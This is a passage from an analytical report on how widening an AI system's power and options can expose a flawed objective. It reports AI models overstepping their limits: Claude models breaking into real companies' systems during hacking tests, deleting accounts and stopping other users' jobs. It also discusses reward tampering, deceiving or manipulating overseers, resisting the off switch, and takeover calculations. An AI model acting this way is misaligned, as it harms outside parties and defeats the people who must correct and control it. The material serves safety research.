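Such a test also requires knowing how much the options have changed, and the name of a permission setting can be misleading. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured this for 13 configurations of three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. They listed 599 outcomes that require some authority, such as deleting a file outside the agent's working folder. For each outcome, they worked out the smallest groups of participants that could achieve it. The participants are the assistant, the user who approves its requests and, in some configurations, a second AI model that reviews those requests.

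| Configuration | Possible outcomes (of 599) | Possible for the assistant alone |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 |

Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes. The larger change is that the assistant no longer needs anyone's approval for the other 279. OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the usual tool for editing files, but the assistant can still edit them through the command line. Gemini's Plan mode also removes the command line, which makes most of the outcomes impossible.

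An additional agent limits a coding assistant only if the assistant can't act without that agent. If the assistant starts ten helpers with the same permissions it has, each of them can delete a file by itself.

For an agent with a flawed proxy, the last column probably matters more than the middle one, because a user who reads the agent's requests can refuse a harmful one. But Chen and colleagues count only who has to take part, so a user who approves everything without looking is counted the same as a careful one. Their figures also don't show which of the things agents can do they would choose to do.

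### The same models in three governments

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) studied the conduct of language models in simulated governments. Each agent played an institution, such as the treasury or the parliament, with its own goals, powers and limits. At each step, an agent read about recent events and wrote what it would do. A separate program, the "Game Master", passed on messages and determined the results. Its instructions didn't tell it to introduce corruption.

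The three forms of government were stylized templates, not models of real countries. The "communist" one had a concentrated executive and central planning. The "socialist" one had an elected legislature, a constitutional court and labor organizations with a formal role in policy. The "federal" one separated the executive, legislature and courts.

An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read 28,112 segments of the transcripts and looked for abuses such as bribery, falsified records and blocked audits. A run counted as a *governance failure* if at least one segment passed the judge's thresholds for severity and confidence. The share of runs that failed was:

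| Model | Socialist | Communist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 87.5% | 75% |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 70% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate ranged from 10% to 80% across the three governments, even though its weights were the same in each. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government affects corruption more than the choice of model does, except for models that fail nearly everywhere.

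It's much less clear that more authority caused the failures. Claude had its highest failure rate under the federal template, which has separated branches, an audit office and courts. If concentrated power were the cause, the rate should have been highest under the communist template. GPT-5-mini did fail slightly more often under the communist template. But the templates also differ in roles, oversight, economic rules and number of agents (21 to 28), and because each role has its own goals, the objectives differ too. Removing the political labels for GPT-5-mini left a similar pattern of failures, so the labels alone probably don't explain the pattern, but any of the other differences might.

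The sample was also small, with only ten runs for each combination of Claude and a template. The 95% confidence interval is 44% to 97% for Claude's 80% rate and 0.3% to 45% for its 10% rate. A gap as large as the one between 10% and 80% would rarely arise by chance, but the gap between 40% and either of those rates plausibly could.

Another difficulty is that a run counts as failed after one flagged segment, so longer runs have more chances to fail. If each segment had a 0.5% chance of being flagged, a run of 100 segments would fail 39% of the time and a run of 200 segments 63%, even if the model behaved no differently. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru acknowledge that run length affects the results.

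They checked the judge against human raters on 200 segments and concluded that the reported rates are slightly too low, because the raters agreed with 82% of its flags and it found 74% of the segments the raters considered corrupt. That may be true of segments, but a single false alarm is enough to fail an entire run. Some flagged examples also concern other people's crimes, such as smugglers bribing transport officers. If the judge treats such reports as failures, a run could fail because a ministry described corruption in which no agent took part.

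A cleaner experiment would keep the government and goals the same and change a single power, such as by removing the agents' ability to transfer money. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru planned such comparisons but report no scores for them. Their results are good evidence that the conduct of a model with fixed weights depends heavily on the institution around it, but weak evidence about the effect of authority itself.

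### Seven runs that reached the internet

In 2026, some models with fixed weights became able to take a wider range of actions by accident. That September, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

All four incidents happened during tests of hacking skill that one outside partner had built. The model had to find a piece of secret information on the computers of a fictional organization. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't list the systems it was allowed to attack. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that released versions have.

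Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set of transcripts that this scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

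The incidents involved seven runs, since four runs of one exercise attacked the same company. Seven in 481 million is not a failure rate, because in most of the other runs the model presumably had neither an open connection nor a reason to use one.

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside computers installed it. One of those computers leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. In another incident, an internal research model's assigned target machine shut down on schedule. The model looked for the target elsewhere and broke into an unrelated organization's system, but stopped after it recognized that the system belonged to a real company.

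Claude Opus 4.7 confused its fictional target with a real company of nearly the same name, then downloaded user data and deleted an account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried to end the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into an outside system and read one person's private information.

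One of the two faults Anthropic identifies is *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the history, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated about 1% as signs of the real internet in its reasoning.

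The other fault is *recklessness*, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. Opus 4.7 is the clearest example because it acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real. It assumed it had permission and hardly ever questioned this. When asked who had given it permission, it admitted every time that nobody had.

To see how often models behave this way, Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated limits. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The other five models Anthropic tested ranged from 12% to 39%, so Mythos 5 was an outlier among older models too.

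The differences between these rates are more informative than their size. A second AI ran the simulations and actively tried to provoke bad behavior. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning also correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. Anthropic doesn't know how often tasks in ordinary use create similar conditions.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the incidents. Under the agreement, METR has access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees can share confidential information with it. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend.

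### Wider options or a flaw already present

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which models attacked real systems that they mistook for simulated ones. On this view, the open connection caused the harm, and the models themselves had changed little. The September assessment gives more weight to faults in the models. The evidence supports parts of both explanations.

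The incidents resemble the outage system's promotion. In a properly sealed exercise, every system the model can reach belongs to the exercise, so a model that attacks whatever it can reach behaves the same, and earns the same score, as one that attacks only what it has permission to attack. They behave differently only once a connection outside the exercise is open. Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company was part of the exercise, partly because the exercise network could reach it. The open connection gave the model more options, although nobody had granted it more authority.

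The incidents can also be explained without assuming that the models acquired a new goal. Anthropic found that the models kept trying to solve the exercise, didn't hide what they had done and pursued no goal beyond the task. In three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems only after the intended route had failed. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its fictional target before it found the real company.

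But access can't explain why the eight models' rates of severe harm ranged from 12% to 82%, since they all faced the same kinds of simulated exercise. A lack of skill doesn't explain the newer models' restraint either, since Anthropic reports in their system card, a document published with a new model, that Mythos 5.1 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5.

Training explains at least some of the difference. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic had early versions of training tasks that were impossible to complete and rewarded the model for stopping. It left them out of the final version, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. A copy trained with a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

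Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a model to cheat, using 80 tasks with exploitable flaws. The training made the model more willing to do harm in simulated hacking scenarios. In one simulation, a model trained to exploit flawed rewards attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 38% of runs. None of the eight production models that Anthropic tested did so in any run.

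So there was a flaw, and it differed from model to model. That doesn't rule out an effect from wider options, because this kind of harm requires a flaw in the objective. The open connection let the flaw affect outsiders. With the connection closed, Mythos 5 would have had the same habits but could not have entered any company's database.

Anthropic thinks the test setup contributed to this conduct, since a model falsely told that it has no internet access has some reason to doubt that what it sees is real. But the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions when testers had deliberately given it internet access, so this kind of conduct doesn't require an accidental connection.

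Anthropic also examined which information would have stopped the models. It restarted them from points in the original transcripts, with the same weights but edited text. For Opus 4.7, the share of restarts in which it went on to interact with the real company's system was:

| Change to the text | Continued with the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Added evidence that the company was real | 67% |
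| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| Instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The added evidence made no difference because Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real. Its conduct depended on whether it had permission, which the original instructions left unclear. A clear boundary would probably have prevented this incident without any change to the model. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. In restarts from just before it committed to its plan, stronger signs of a real network raised the share in which it reasoned that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the exercise at about the same rate. It abandoned its original route only when the text explicitly stated that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of restarts.

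Context also changed the models' behavior during a single run. Anthropic paused Mythos 5's transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share then fell below 30% and was close to zero for a long stretch, including when the model published the harmful software. After the system condensed the transcript to save space, the share rose to about 40%.

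The weights were the same throughout, so this decline must have come from the accumulating text. Reminders about which systems were in scope also lost their effect over time. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of restarts when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading it. This is closer to what people mean by corruption than anything in the budget model, because the language model's judgment became worse during the run. A model with frozen weights can still change how it weighs evidence, and a long run with wide access gives it more time to drift.

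### The experienced mountain guide

A company may also widen a model's access because the model behaves well. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, that of all the models it had released, this one was the best aligned, by a significant margin and on almost every measure, and probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

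The system card explains this with an analogy to mountain guides. An experienced guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in more danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places.

Anthropic gives three reasons why the same could happen with a capable model. Its mistakes can do more harm. It often solves problems in ways that ordinary users find hard to follow, so they are less likely to notice when something is wrong. And because it usually works well, people give it more access and supervise it less.

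In a hypothetical example, an older model acts recklessly in one task out of 1,000 and causes $100 of damage each time. A newer model does so in only one task out of 10,000, but its wider access raises the damage to $10,000 each time. The average damage per task rises from 10 cents to $1, even though the newer model acts recklessly a tenth as often.

Wider access can make a model's mistakes more harmful, as an incident with an early version of Mythos Preview shows. A researcher asked the model to stop one test running on a shared server. Despite warnings to be careful, it stopped all similar tests, including those of other users. A model that could only suggest commands in a chat window might have made the same mistake, but the researcher could have caught it before running the command.

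The system card attributes the higher risk mainly to new capabilities and uses rather than to any decline in alignment. This is the developer's judgment, and it doesn't isolate the effect of power, because Mythos Preview and the model before it differ in their weights, their training and the work people give them. Some of the extra risk may also come from the same kinds of error doing more damage.

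The improvement in average behavior didn't seem to extend to every situation. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview acted more aggressively than previous models when told to pursue only one goal against competitors. Mythos Preview was also more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue sabotaging safeguards if a transcript showed it already doing so. The first result is more relevant here because the mathematical models are based on the assumption that an AI pursues one goal to the exclusion of everything else.

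Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model already worked extensively as an autonomous agent inside the company. It couldn't manage access permissions, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that the report considers. Anthropic therefore couldn't rule out any of them through restricted access alone, and also had to rely on the model's character and on monitoring.

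By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It cited the hacking incidents. But the company's report said its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later attributed the change to greater uncertainty, so the new rating reflects less confidence in its earlier assessment and doesn't measure how much riskier its models have become.

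## Why errors corrected at low power may go uncorrected at high power

People can correct a faulty proxy only if they can see the decline it causes and still control the system. When they can, they usually do. If the outage system raised its reporting threshold to a hundred years, customers would complain, and the company would take back control of the threshold or score the system on something else. Wider options would cause only brief setbacks if people always caught faulty proxies this quickly, but more power can make the decline harder to see and the system harder to control.

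### Changing the proxy in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add correction to their budget model. At regular intervals, people look at the state of the world and decide whether to keep the proxy, replace it or switch the AI off. Without further assumptions, people can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching the AI off immediately, because before the first review it could raise a feature in the proxy very slightly while enormously lowering one the proxy omits.

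Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the AI is efficient, which means it lowers an omitted feature only to free resources for the proxy. Their rule for choosing the proxy is to use the features with the highest *sensitivity*, which is how much the intended objective V rises for each extra unit of budget spent on a feature. Any small, efficient change that raises this proxy also raises V. The sensitivities shift as the world changes, so people have to keep updating the proxy.

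The earlier example with V = x + y, a budget of 20 and floors of 0 shows how this works. Suppose the world starts at x = 4 and y = 1. At that point y is eight times as sensitive as x, so people choose y as the proxy. The AI spends the spare budget in the first month and then gives up one unit of x each month:

| Month | x | y (the proxy) | Intended objective V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
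| 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

By the second monthly review, x has become the more sensitive feature, so people switch the proxy to x. At that point V has fallen only 0.06 from its peak of 6.64. An AI five times as fast, with the same proxy and options, would reach the bottom row before the first review, with V lower than at the start. The guarantee therefore requires the AI to change the world slowly compared with how fast people react. It also requires the AI not to hinder them from adjusting the proxy.

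Neth objects that the rule is too hard for people to follow. To find the most sensitive features, they would have to measure every feature and its effect on V, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy.

He proposes a less demanding rule, which he calls "chill optimization". People let the AI maximize the best proxy they have, stop it when V starts to fall, and try to build a better proxy before restarting it. They need to know only whether V is rising or falling. In the example, they would stop the AI after the third month with V at 6, still above its starting level. The rule doesn't guarantee an improvement, since V may fall from the beginning, but it limits the loss.

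Even this rule requires people to know which way V is moving and why. Outages might rise in a stormy year even if the system's repairs were helping, or fall in a mild year even if it was neglecting them. People must also be able to switch the AI off. Neth thinks this is probably easier to ensure than an ideal proxy for every state of the world, but he doesn't take it for granted.

### When the measure becomes an option

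In an example from Arbital's *Environmental goals*, people want an AI to put an apricot on a plate, and they press a reward button when it does. They intend this to be the only effective way for the AI to get the reward. A more capable AI might also get the reward by changing what the button does to its input or by taking over the reward channel, so it would no longer need to deliver the apricot, even though doing so would still earn a reward.

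Researchers often call this *wireheading*. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as a special kind of reward hacking that needs a different remedy. Designers can replace a reward that measures the wrong thing with a better one. But an agent that controls the measurement can falsify the better reward too, so the designers have to put the reward signal out of its reach.

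*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that this is especially worrying when a person provides the reward, because an agent may then gain by coercing or harming that person. The agent might also gain by deceiving the person. If the outage system could write the reports that managers read, the proxy updates and the decision to stop would depend on what it wrote.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyzed when an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward. By their definition, an agent can tamper with the program that computes its reward, including the feedback used to update that program, or with the information the program receives.

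Their example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program mistakenly favors rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also walk around the user and step on two switches that set the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An agent that maximizes the reward it will receive sets both rewards to positive and collects all the rocks and diamonds. If the agent could neither reach the switches nor avoid the user, it would end up with the right reward.

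In another version, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. The reward program counts the diamonds the camera shows in the goal area, so the agent earns the most by covering the lens with pictures and going there.

Everitt and colleagues look for designs that remove an agent's reason to tamper with its reward function. In one, the agent judges future outcomes by its present reward function, so it gains nothing by switching to one that gives higher rewards. But if the agent in their example foresees that a correction would change its later actions, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. This protects the faulty proxy from the update that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rely on.

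A variant of this design plans as if its present reward function would guide all its future actions. Since it ignores the effect of a correction, it has no reason to avoid the user or step on the switches. In the example, it gets corrected and collects diamonds. The result assumes that the reward function influences the world only through the agent's actions. The assumption could fail if, for instance, other people could inspect the function, because the agent might then change it to win their cooperation.

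Designers could prevent the camera trick by basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that knows it has covered its lens with pictures doesn't believe it has collected diamonds. But the reward program would have to interpret those beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that none of these designs provides a good reward function, so an agent with no incentive to tamper can still maximize a bad proxy.

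### Learning what the reward is about

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that advanced agents will tend to tamper because they can't determine from observation what a reward means. Suppose the outage system reads its monthly score from a file. The score may matter because it reflects good service, or only the number in the file may matter. Every month so far fits both interpretations.

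Cohen defends the argument's six assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The four that lead the agent to try tampering are that it forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does, rationally weighs the benefits and drawbacks of learning, has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that only the physical signal counts, and can test that hypothesis with little loss.

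In an invented example, a system is unsure whether its reward depends on good service or only on a number in a file. Changing the file once would lose it 1 unit of reward in the first case and gain it 1,000 units in the second, so the change is worth trying if the system gives the second case a probability above about 0.1%. The uncertainty affects what the system does only when it can reach the file, although its objective is the same with or without access.

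The other two assumptions are about whether the agent would succeed. One is that an agent with enough kinds of action can probably achieve anything that people can't rule out in theory. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents if winning is possible. Cohen needs both to conclude that such an agent would end up killing everyone to secure its reward. They are much stronger than anything needed to explain a falsified outage report.

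One reply is that reinforcement learning may not produce an agent that aims at reward. Cohen answers that an agent can't do some tasks well unless it does. An agent that gets fifty attempts at an unfamiliar video game has to use its score to find out what counts as success and then pursue that. This example shows that a capable agent must learn from reward, but not that it must value reward no matter how it gets it. A person can use a game's score to learn the rules without wanting to edit the score file.

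Developers can also design agents for which the assumptions don't hold. Cohen grants that an agent that has only played chess may strongly favor the simple hypothesis that winning earns the reward. An agent that plans only a short time ahead has less to gain from an experiment. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that judges each plan by the least favorable of its plausible models of the world. If tampering would displease the operators and earn little under one of those models, the agent doesn't try it, even as a test. These designs may limit what the agent can do, which gives developers a reason to drop them.

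Cohen also doubts Everitt and colleagues' remedy for false inputs. He argues that it works only if the agent already has a correct model of its environment, which nobody can write by hand for the real world. Everitt and colleagues do allow the agent to learn its model, but their remedy then requires that the agent's observations at least sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. The disagreement is partly about whether an agent with many ways to control what it observes would meet this requirement.

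### The off switch

The stopping rule fails if the AI can prevent people from using the switch, or if using it no longer helps. In Cohen's example of the second case, an agent that never considers being switched off might still start another program to carry on its plan, because a plan that depends on constant instructions is fragile. If people then switched off the original agent, the plan would continue.

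Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026) examines why an agent might weaken human control even if its goal is good. If the agent treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected, any chance that people will override it lowers how much of the goal it expects to achieve. Clark says that this gives the agent an incentive to reduce that chance if it has a worthwhile way to do so, and only a "regret" if it has none.

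An AI that cares about people's welfare may still have an incentive to manipulate those who can override it, because they may be a tiny share of the people it cares about. Suppose an AI's goal is the total welfare of a million customers, and ten managers among them can override it. In Clark's model, manipulating the managers reduces that total by at most their share of it, or 0.001%. The AI benefits on balance if freedom from interference would advance its goal by more than that. The managers could keep their formal authority but never see a reason to use it.

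The calculation depends on adding up welfare this way and on the agent being sure of itself. An agent that expects to make mistakes has a reason to protect the people who can correct them. Clark also notes that researchers dispute how common such settled goals are, so the model describes an incentive but does not predict how often an AI will act on it.

### Damage that comes too late to correct

Correction can fail even if the AI doesn't interfere with anyone, because real damage is often permanent. If loosened safety settings let a surge destroy a city's transformers, restoring the settings won't repair the transformers or bring back patients who died in the blackout. The budget model leaves out permanent damage. In it, people can repair even the worst state by changing the proxy, because the AI can raise x again as easily as it lowered it.

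Rare disasters also give little warning. Suppose the system's changes raise the chance of a catastrophic blackout from 0.1% to 1% a month. Even at the higher rate, a year passes without a blackout 89% of the time. A manager who waits for V to fall would probably see a year of fewer reported outages and conclude that the changes had worked.

Slow harms cause a different problem. If neglected lines take three years to start failing, three years of neglect will have built up by the time the company sees the first failures. Stopping the system then prevents further neglect but not the failures that past neglect will cause. Wider power makes this worse if it lets the system neglect more lines during the delay.

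### What a good record shows

Before the promotion, the outage system's record is excellent. A system whose objective was for customers to have electricity would choose much the same repairs as one whose objective was a low count. If the two would have made identical choices, a hundred good months are no evidence for one objective over the other. The record does show that the system is competent and that its objective gives good results with the options it had.

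A test that offers the new option can distinguish a system pursuing good service from one pursuing a low count. Suppose the company thinks the two are equally likely. It adds a simulated control for the reporting threshold, and a system pursuing a low count would misuse it nine times in ten. If the system leaves the control alone, the probability that it is pursuing a low count falls from 50% to about 9%. But if the system can recognize the simulation and has a reason to behave well until it is promoted, passing the test may provide almost no evidence about which goal it is pursuing.

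Carlsmith gives another reason why an AI's conduct can change as its power grows. In his account, the AI's choice between its best option for seizing power and its best alternative depends on how much it wants the power, how content it is without it, how much it dislikes the necessary steps and how much it fears failure. Suppose an AI values its ordinary work at 10, a successful seizure at 50 and a failed one at −100. Attempting a seizure is then worth more than ordinary work only if the chance of success exceeds 73%. If growing power raises that chance from 50% to 95%, the AI stops behaving well even though it values each outcome the same.

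Carlsmith notes that much of the classic case for AI takeover assumes a system that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Fear of failure would hardly restrain such a system, and it could probably find a route that avoided any steps it disliked. He thinks people should try not to create an AI this powerful, and that they may well succeed. But he expects a broader condition, "global vulnerability", to be much harder to avoid. In this condition, people keep control only because AIs choose not to seize it or because active efforts to restrict them succeed.

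If an AI would use its first real chance to take control, and would succeed, people can't count on learning from the failure. The AI has to behave well the first time it has such a chance, when people have had no earlier case of the same kind to learn from.

The 2026 break-ins that Anthropic disclosed were a much smaller surprise of this sort. Anthropic later raised its risk rating, so its earlier evidence evidently hadn't established how its models would behave when they could reach real systems.

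### A test that assumes unlimited power

One response is to judge an AI's design without relying on limits to its power. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky asks whether an AI would cause harm if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would, he says, developers should treat this as a bug, even if they are sure the AI will never have such power.

He compares it with a rocket whose software would crash if four planets lined up. NASA wouldn't keep the software just because no such alignment was due for a century. The crash would show that the program handled some general case incorrectly, and the same fault might appear in other circumstances.

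The outage system fails this test because a system that minimizes the outage count would choose an empty report over working power lines. This is clear without working out when the system might gain control of the thresholds.

An AI can pass the test without being able to use unlimited power well. It could pause whenever it gained an ability that its programmers hadn't approved, or consider only the kinds of plans they had allowed. Yudkowsky prefers these designs to having people watch for sudden gains and press a pause button, since people may not react in time. He still recommends physical barriers and other restrictions in case the design fails.

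The test is a thought experiment, and nobody can run it on a neural network whose objective they don't know. It also sets a very high standard, and Carlsmith thinks alignment work has focused too much on extremes such as AIs that people could trust with any amount of power. Still, the test is useful for finding faults. If developers can already describe an option that would make their system do harm, they know its safety depends on denying it that option.

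### Increasing power in steps

People may not have to predict how an AI will behave with great power. They could increase its power slightly, see what it does, and continue only if the results are good. Each step would then provide evidence about the next.

Increasing power gradually and correcting errors along the way works well when harm grows smoothly and people can measure it. With the earlier proxy U = x and intended objective V = x − x²/100, increasing the system's reach from 50 to 60 lowers V from 25 to 24. People who notice the drop can return to 50 after V has fallen by only 1. If they had gone straight from 50 to 200, V would have fallen to −200.

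Small steps can even expose a fault before it does much harm. Suppose the electricity company lets its system raise the reporting threshold by up to one minute. The system immediately raises it by the full minute, and the count drops slightly without any extra repairs. The company has learned that the system will raise the threshold to lower the count, and almost nobody has lost service.

The same experiment would fail if the system left the threshold alone because it expected to get a larger allowance later by doing so. It would also fail if the damage took years to appear and the company went to the next step after a month. Results at one small step also may not predict results at the next. Pan and colleagues' agents switched abruptly to harmful behavior as their networks grew, so good results from networks just below the size where the switch occurred would have been misleading.

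Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee is in effect a mathematical version of this approach, since it covers only small changes and requires a new check after each. It also shows that the approach works only if people can tell whether things improved, finish checking before the AI moves much further, and remain able to change its proxy or stop it.

Some kinds of power are hard to divide into steps that meet these conditions. A company can raise a spending limit by a dollar or a threshold by a minute. But if a system gains the ability to rewrite, even once, the records people use to judge it, the evidence from that step may already be false.

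## Objections: AI systems may not maximize, and humans face the same problem

The AI in the budget model gives up ten units of something people value to gain 0.07 units of something else because the trade raises its score. Few people would do this, and it isn't obvious that AI systems would either. If they don't search hard for the highest score, much of the mathematics doesn't apply to them. Critics can also object that the argument proves too much, because people's values differ slightly too, and the same reasoning seems to make any person with enough power a disaster for everyone else.

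### Pressure in training and pressure from the system

Developers apply optimization pressure during training by adjusting a network towards whatever earns more reward. The trained system also applies optimization pressure if it compares plans and picks the one with the highest score. But a system can be trained under strong optimization pressure and still not compare plans this way.

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022), in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, writes that reward shapes an agent's habits of thought, but the agent need not be trying to maximize reward. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that even a simple reward can produce a network with complicated inner workings. The reward is therefore a poor guide to what the network is trying to do, if it is trying to do anything.

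Suppose the electricity company trains thousands of versions of its outage system in a simulator where they can change the reporting threshold, and keeps the version with the lowest count. That version may have only a reflex to raise the threshold whenever it can. It never compares plans, but it acts as a maximizer would because the training process searched for behavior that lowers the count. If the company instead leaves the threshold out of the simulator and adds the control later, a system that runs on reflexes will probably ignore it, while a system that plans will work out how the control affects the count and use it.

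Whether an AI system does its own searching therefore matters most when people give it more options after training. It matters much less in the training experiments, where reinforcement learning found the hacks, and in best-of-n sampling, where a separate program picks the answer. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiment, the language model only wrote answers, and the gold score still fell.

### An agent that cares about the thing itself

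Turner mainly criticizes designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. If developers succeed in making the actor seek high grades, it will look for any plan that fools the grader. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence.

Turner thinks a different kind of agent avoids the problem. In his example, a mother wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, but then he would gain by deceiving her, and would get better at it as he got smarter. If she instead made him care about working hard, he would gain nothing from a plan that only looked like work. In one scene, the boy who cares about working hard walks away from friends who are discussing a video game, because he expects that he would otherwise daydream about it in class. He protects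 his motivation because if he lost it, he would do less work.

Turner's companion post, *Alignment allows nonrobust decision influences*, describes a value as a large collection of small influences on decisions. A taste for candy might include reaching for candy on sight and planning to get some when hungry. A person who lost a few of these influences would still want candy. On this account, nothing in the mind computes a single candy score, so a search has no flawed formula to exploit.

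Another post, *RL training processes create actors, not graders*, reports a clarification from Turner that narrows his claim. He objects to an agent that includes its own grader in its picture of the world and aims its plans at getting a high grade, but not to an agent that simply lists several plans and grades them.

Turner accepts that even the better kind of agent is subject to the optimizer's curse, but he thinks the severity varies. Someone choosing among three research projects might reject the best one because they were in a bad mood when they considered it, but that mistake wouldn't be catastrophic. A much larger search would be riskier, though Turner expects a reflective agent to avoid the plans most likely to mislead it. He concedes that an outside adversary who controlled what the agent saw could still fool it.

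These arguments are persuasive against the idea that every intelligent agent searches for flaws in its own judgment, but they offer the electricity company's customers much less reassurance. A system that cares about a low count isn't fooling itself when it raises the threshold to a hundred years, because it expects a low count and gets one. Turner's reasoning implies that an agent will protect whatever it cares about, which helps people only if training has made it care about something close to what they want. He says himself that a superintelligent agent would kill everyone if it valued paperclips, cared nothing for people and optimized the whole future.

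### How close is close enough

How close the agent's values have to be to human values is an open question, and Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks pessimists have answered it too quickly. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she points out that people would probably disagree about values even after long reflection, and that one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values are therefore a region rather than a point, and an AI whose values fell in that region would be no worse, on average, than some other human in charge.

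Yudkowsky argued that value is "fragile". If we leave out boredom, for instance, the best possible future might be one perfect moment replayed forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks wrong, but a network that has learned from photographs hardly ever leaves out the nose. A child drawing from memory might make that mistake, just as a philosopher listing human values from memory might leave out boredom. Grace also says she can't think of a concrete goal that is close enough to human values for training to produce it but would still be disastrous.

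Whether she is right depends on what "close" means. Suppose the proxy is never off by more than 1. At worst, it overrates the outcome the AI selects by 1 and underrates the best outcome by 1, so the selected outcome is worth at most 2 less than the best one available. This holds for any number of options. Adding options can't make the best available outcome worse, so more power could never leave people more than 2 worse off than before.

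The guarantee holds only if the error is small at every outcome, including outcomes nobody has seen. The earlier proxy U = x, for a true value of x − x²/100, is off by 0.25 when x is 5 and by 400 when x is 200. More training data from familiar cases would not reveal the larger error. A learned objective can therefore be very close to human values wherever anyone has checked but very far from them elsewhere, and wider options let a system reach those unchecked outcomes.

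The face analogy has a similar weakness. A network that generates faces produces typical ones, but a search for the image that a face detector scores highest often finds something that looks nothing like a face. Grace's analogy seems to fit systems that imitate people better than systems that maximize, so it matters how many systems will maximize.

Grace expects fewer AI systems to be maximizers than pessimists assume. Perfect maximization takes more computation than any physical system has, so every real agent falls short of it. She describes agents that fall furthest short as "weak pseudo-agents", which make some result more likely without looking for new ways to achieve it. For example, a household robot might run on a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north", and could tidy a house reliably without ever considering buying the house next door to tidy that too.

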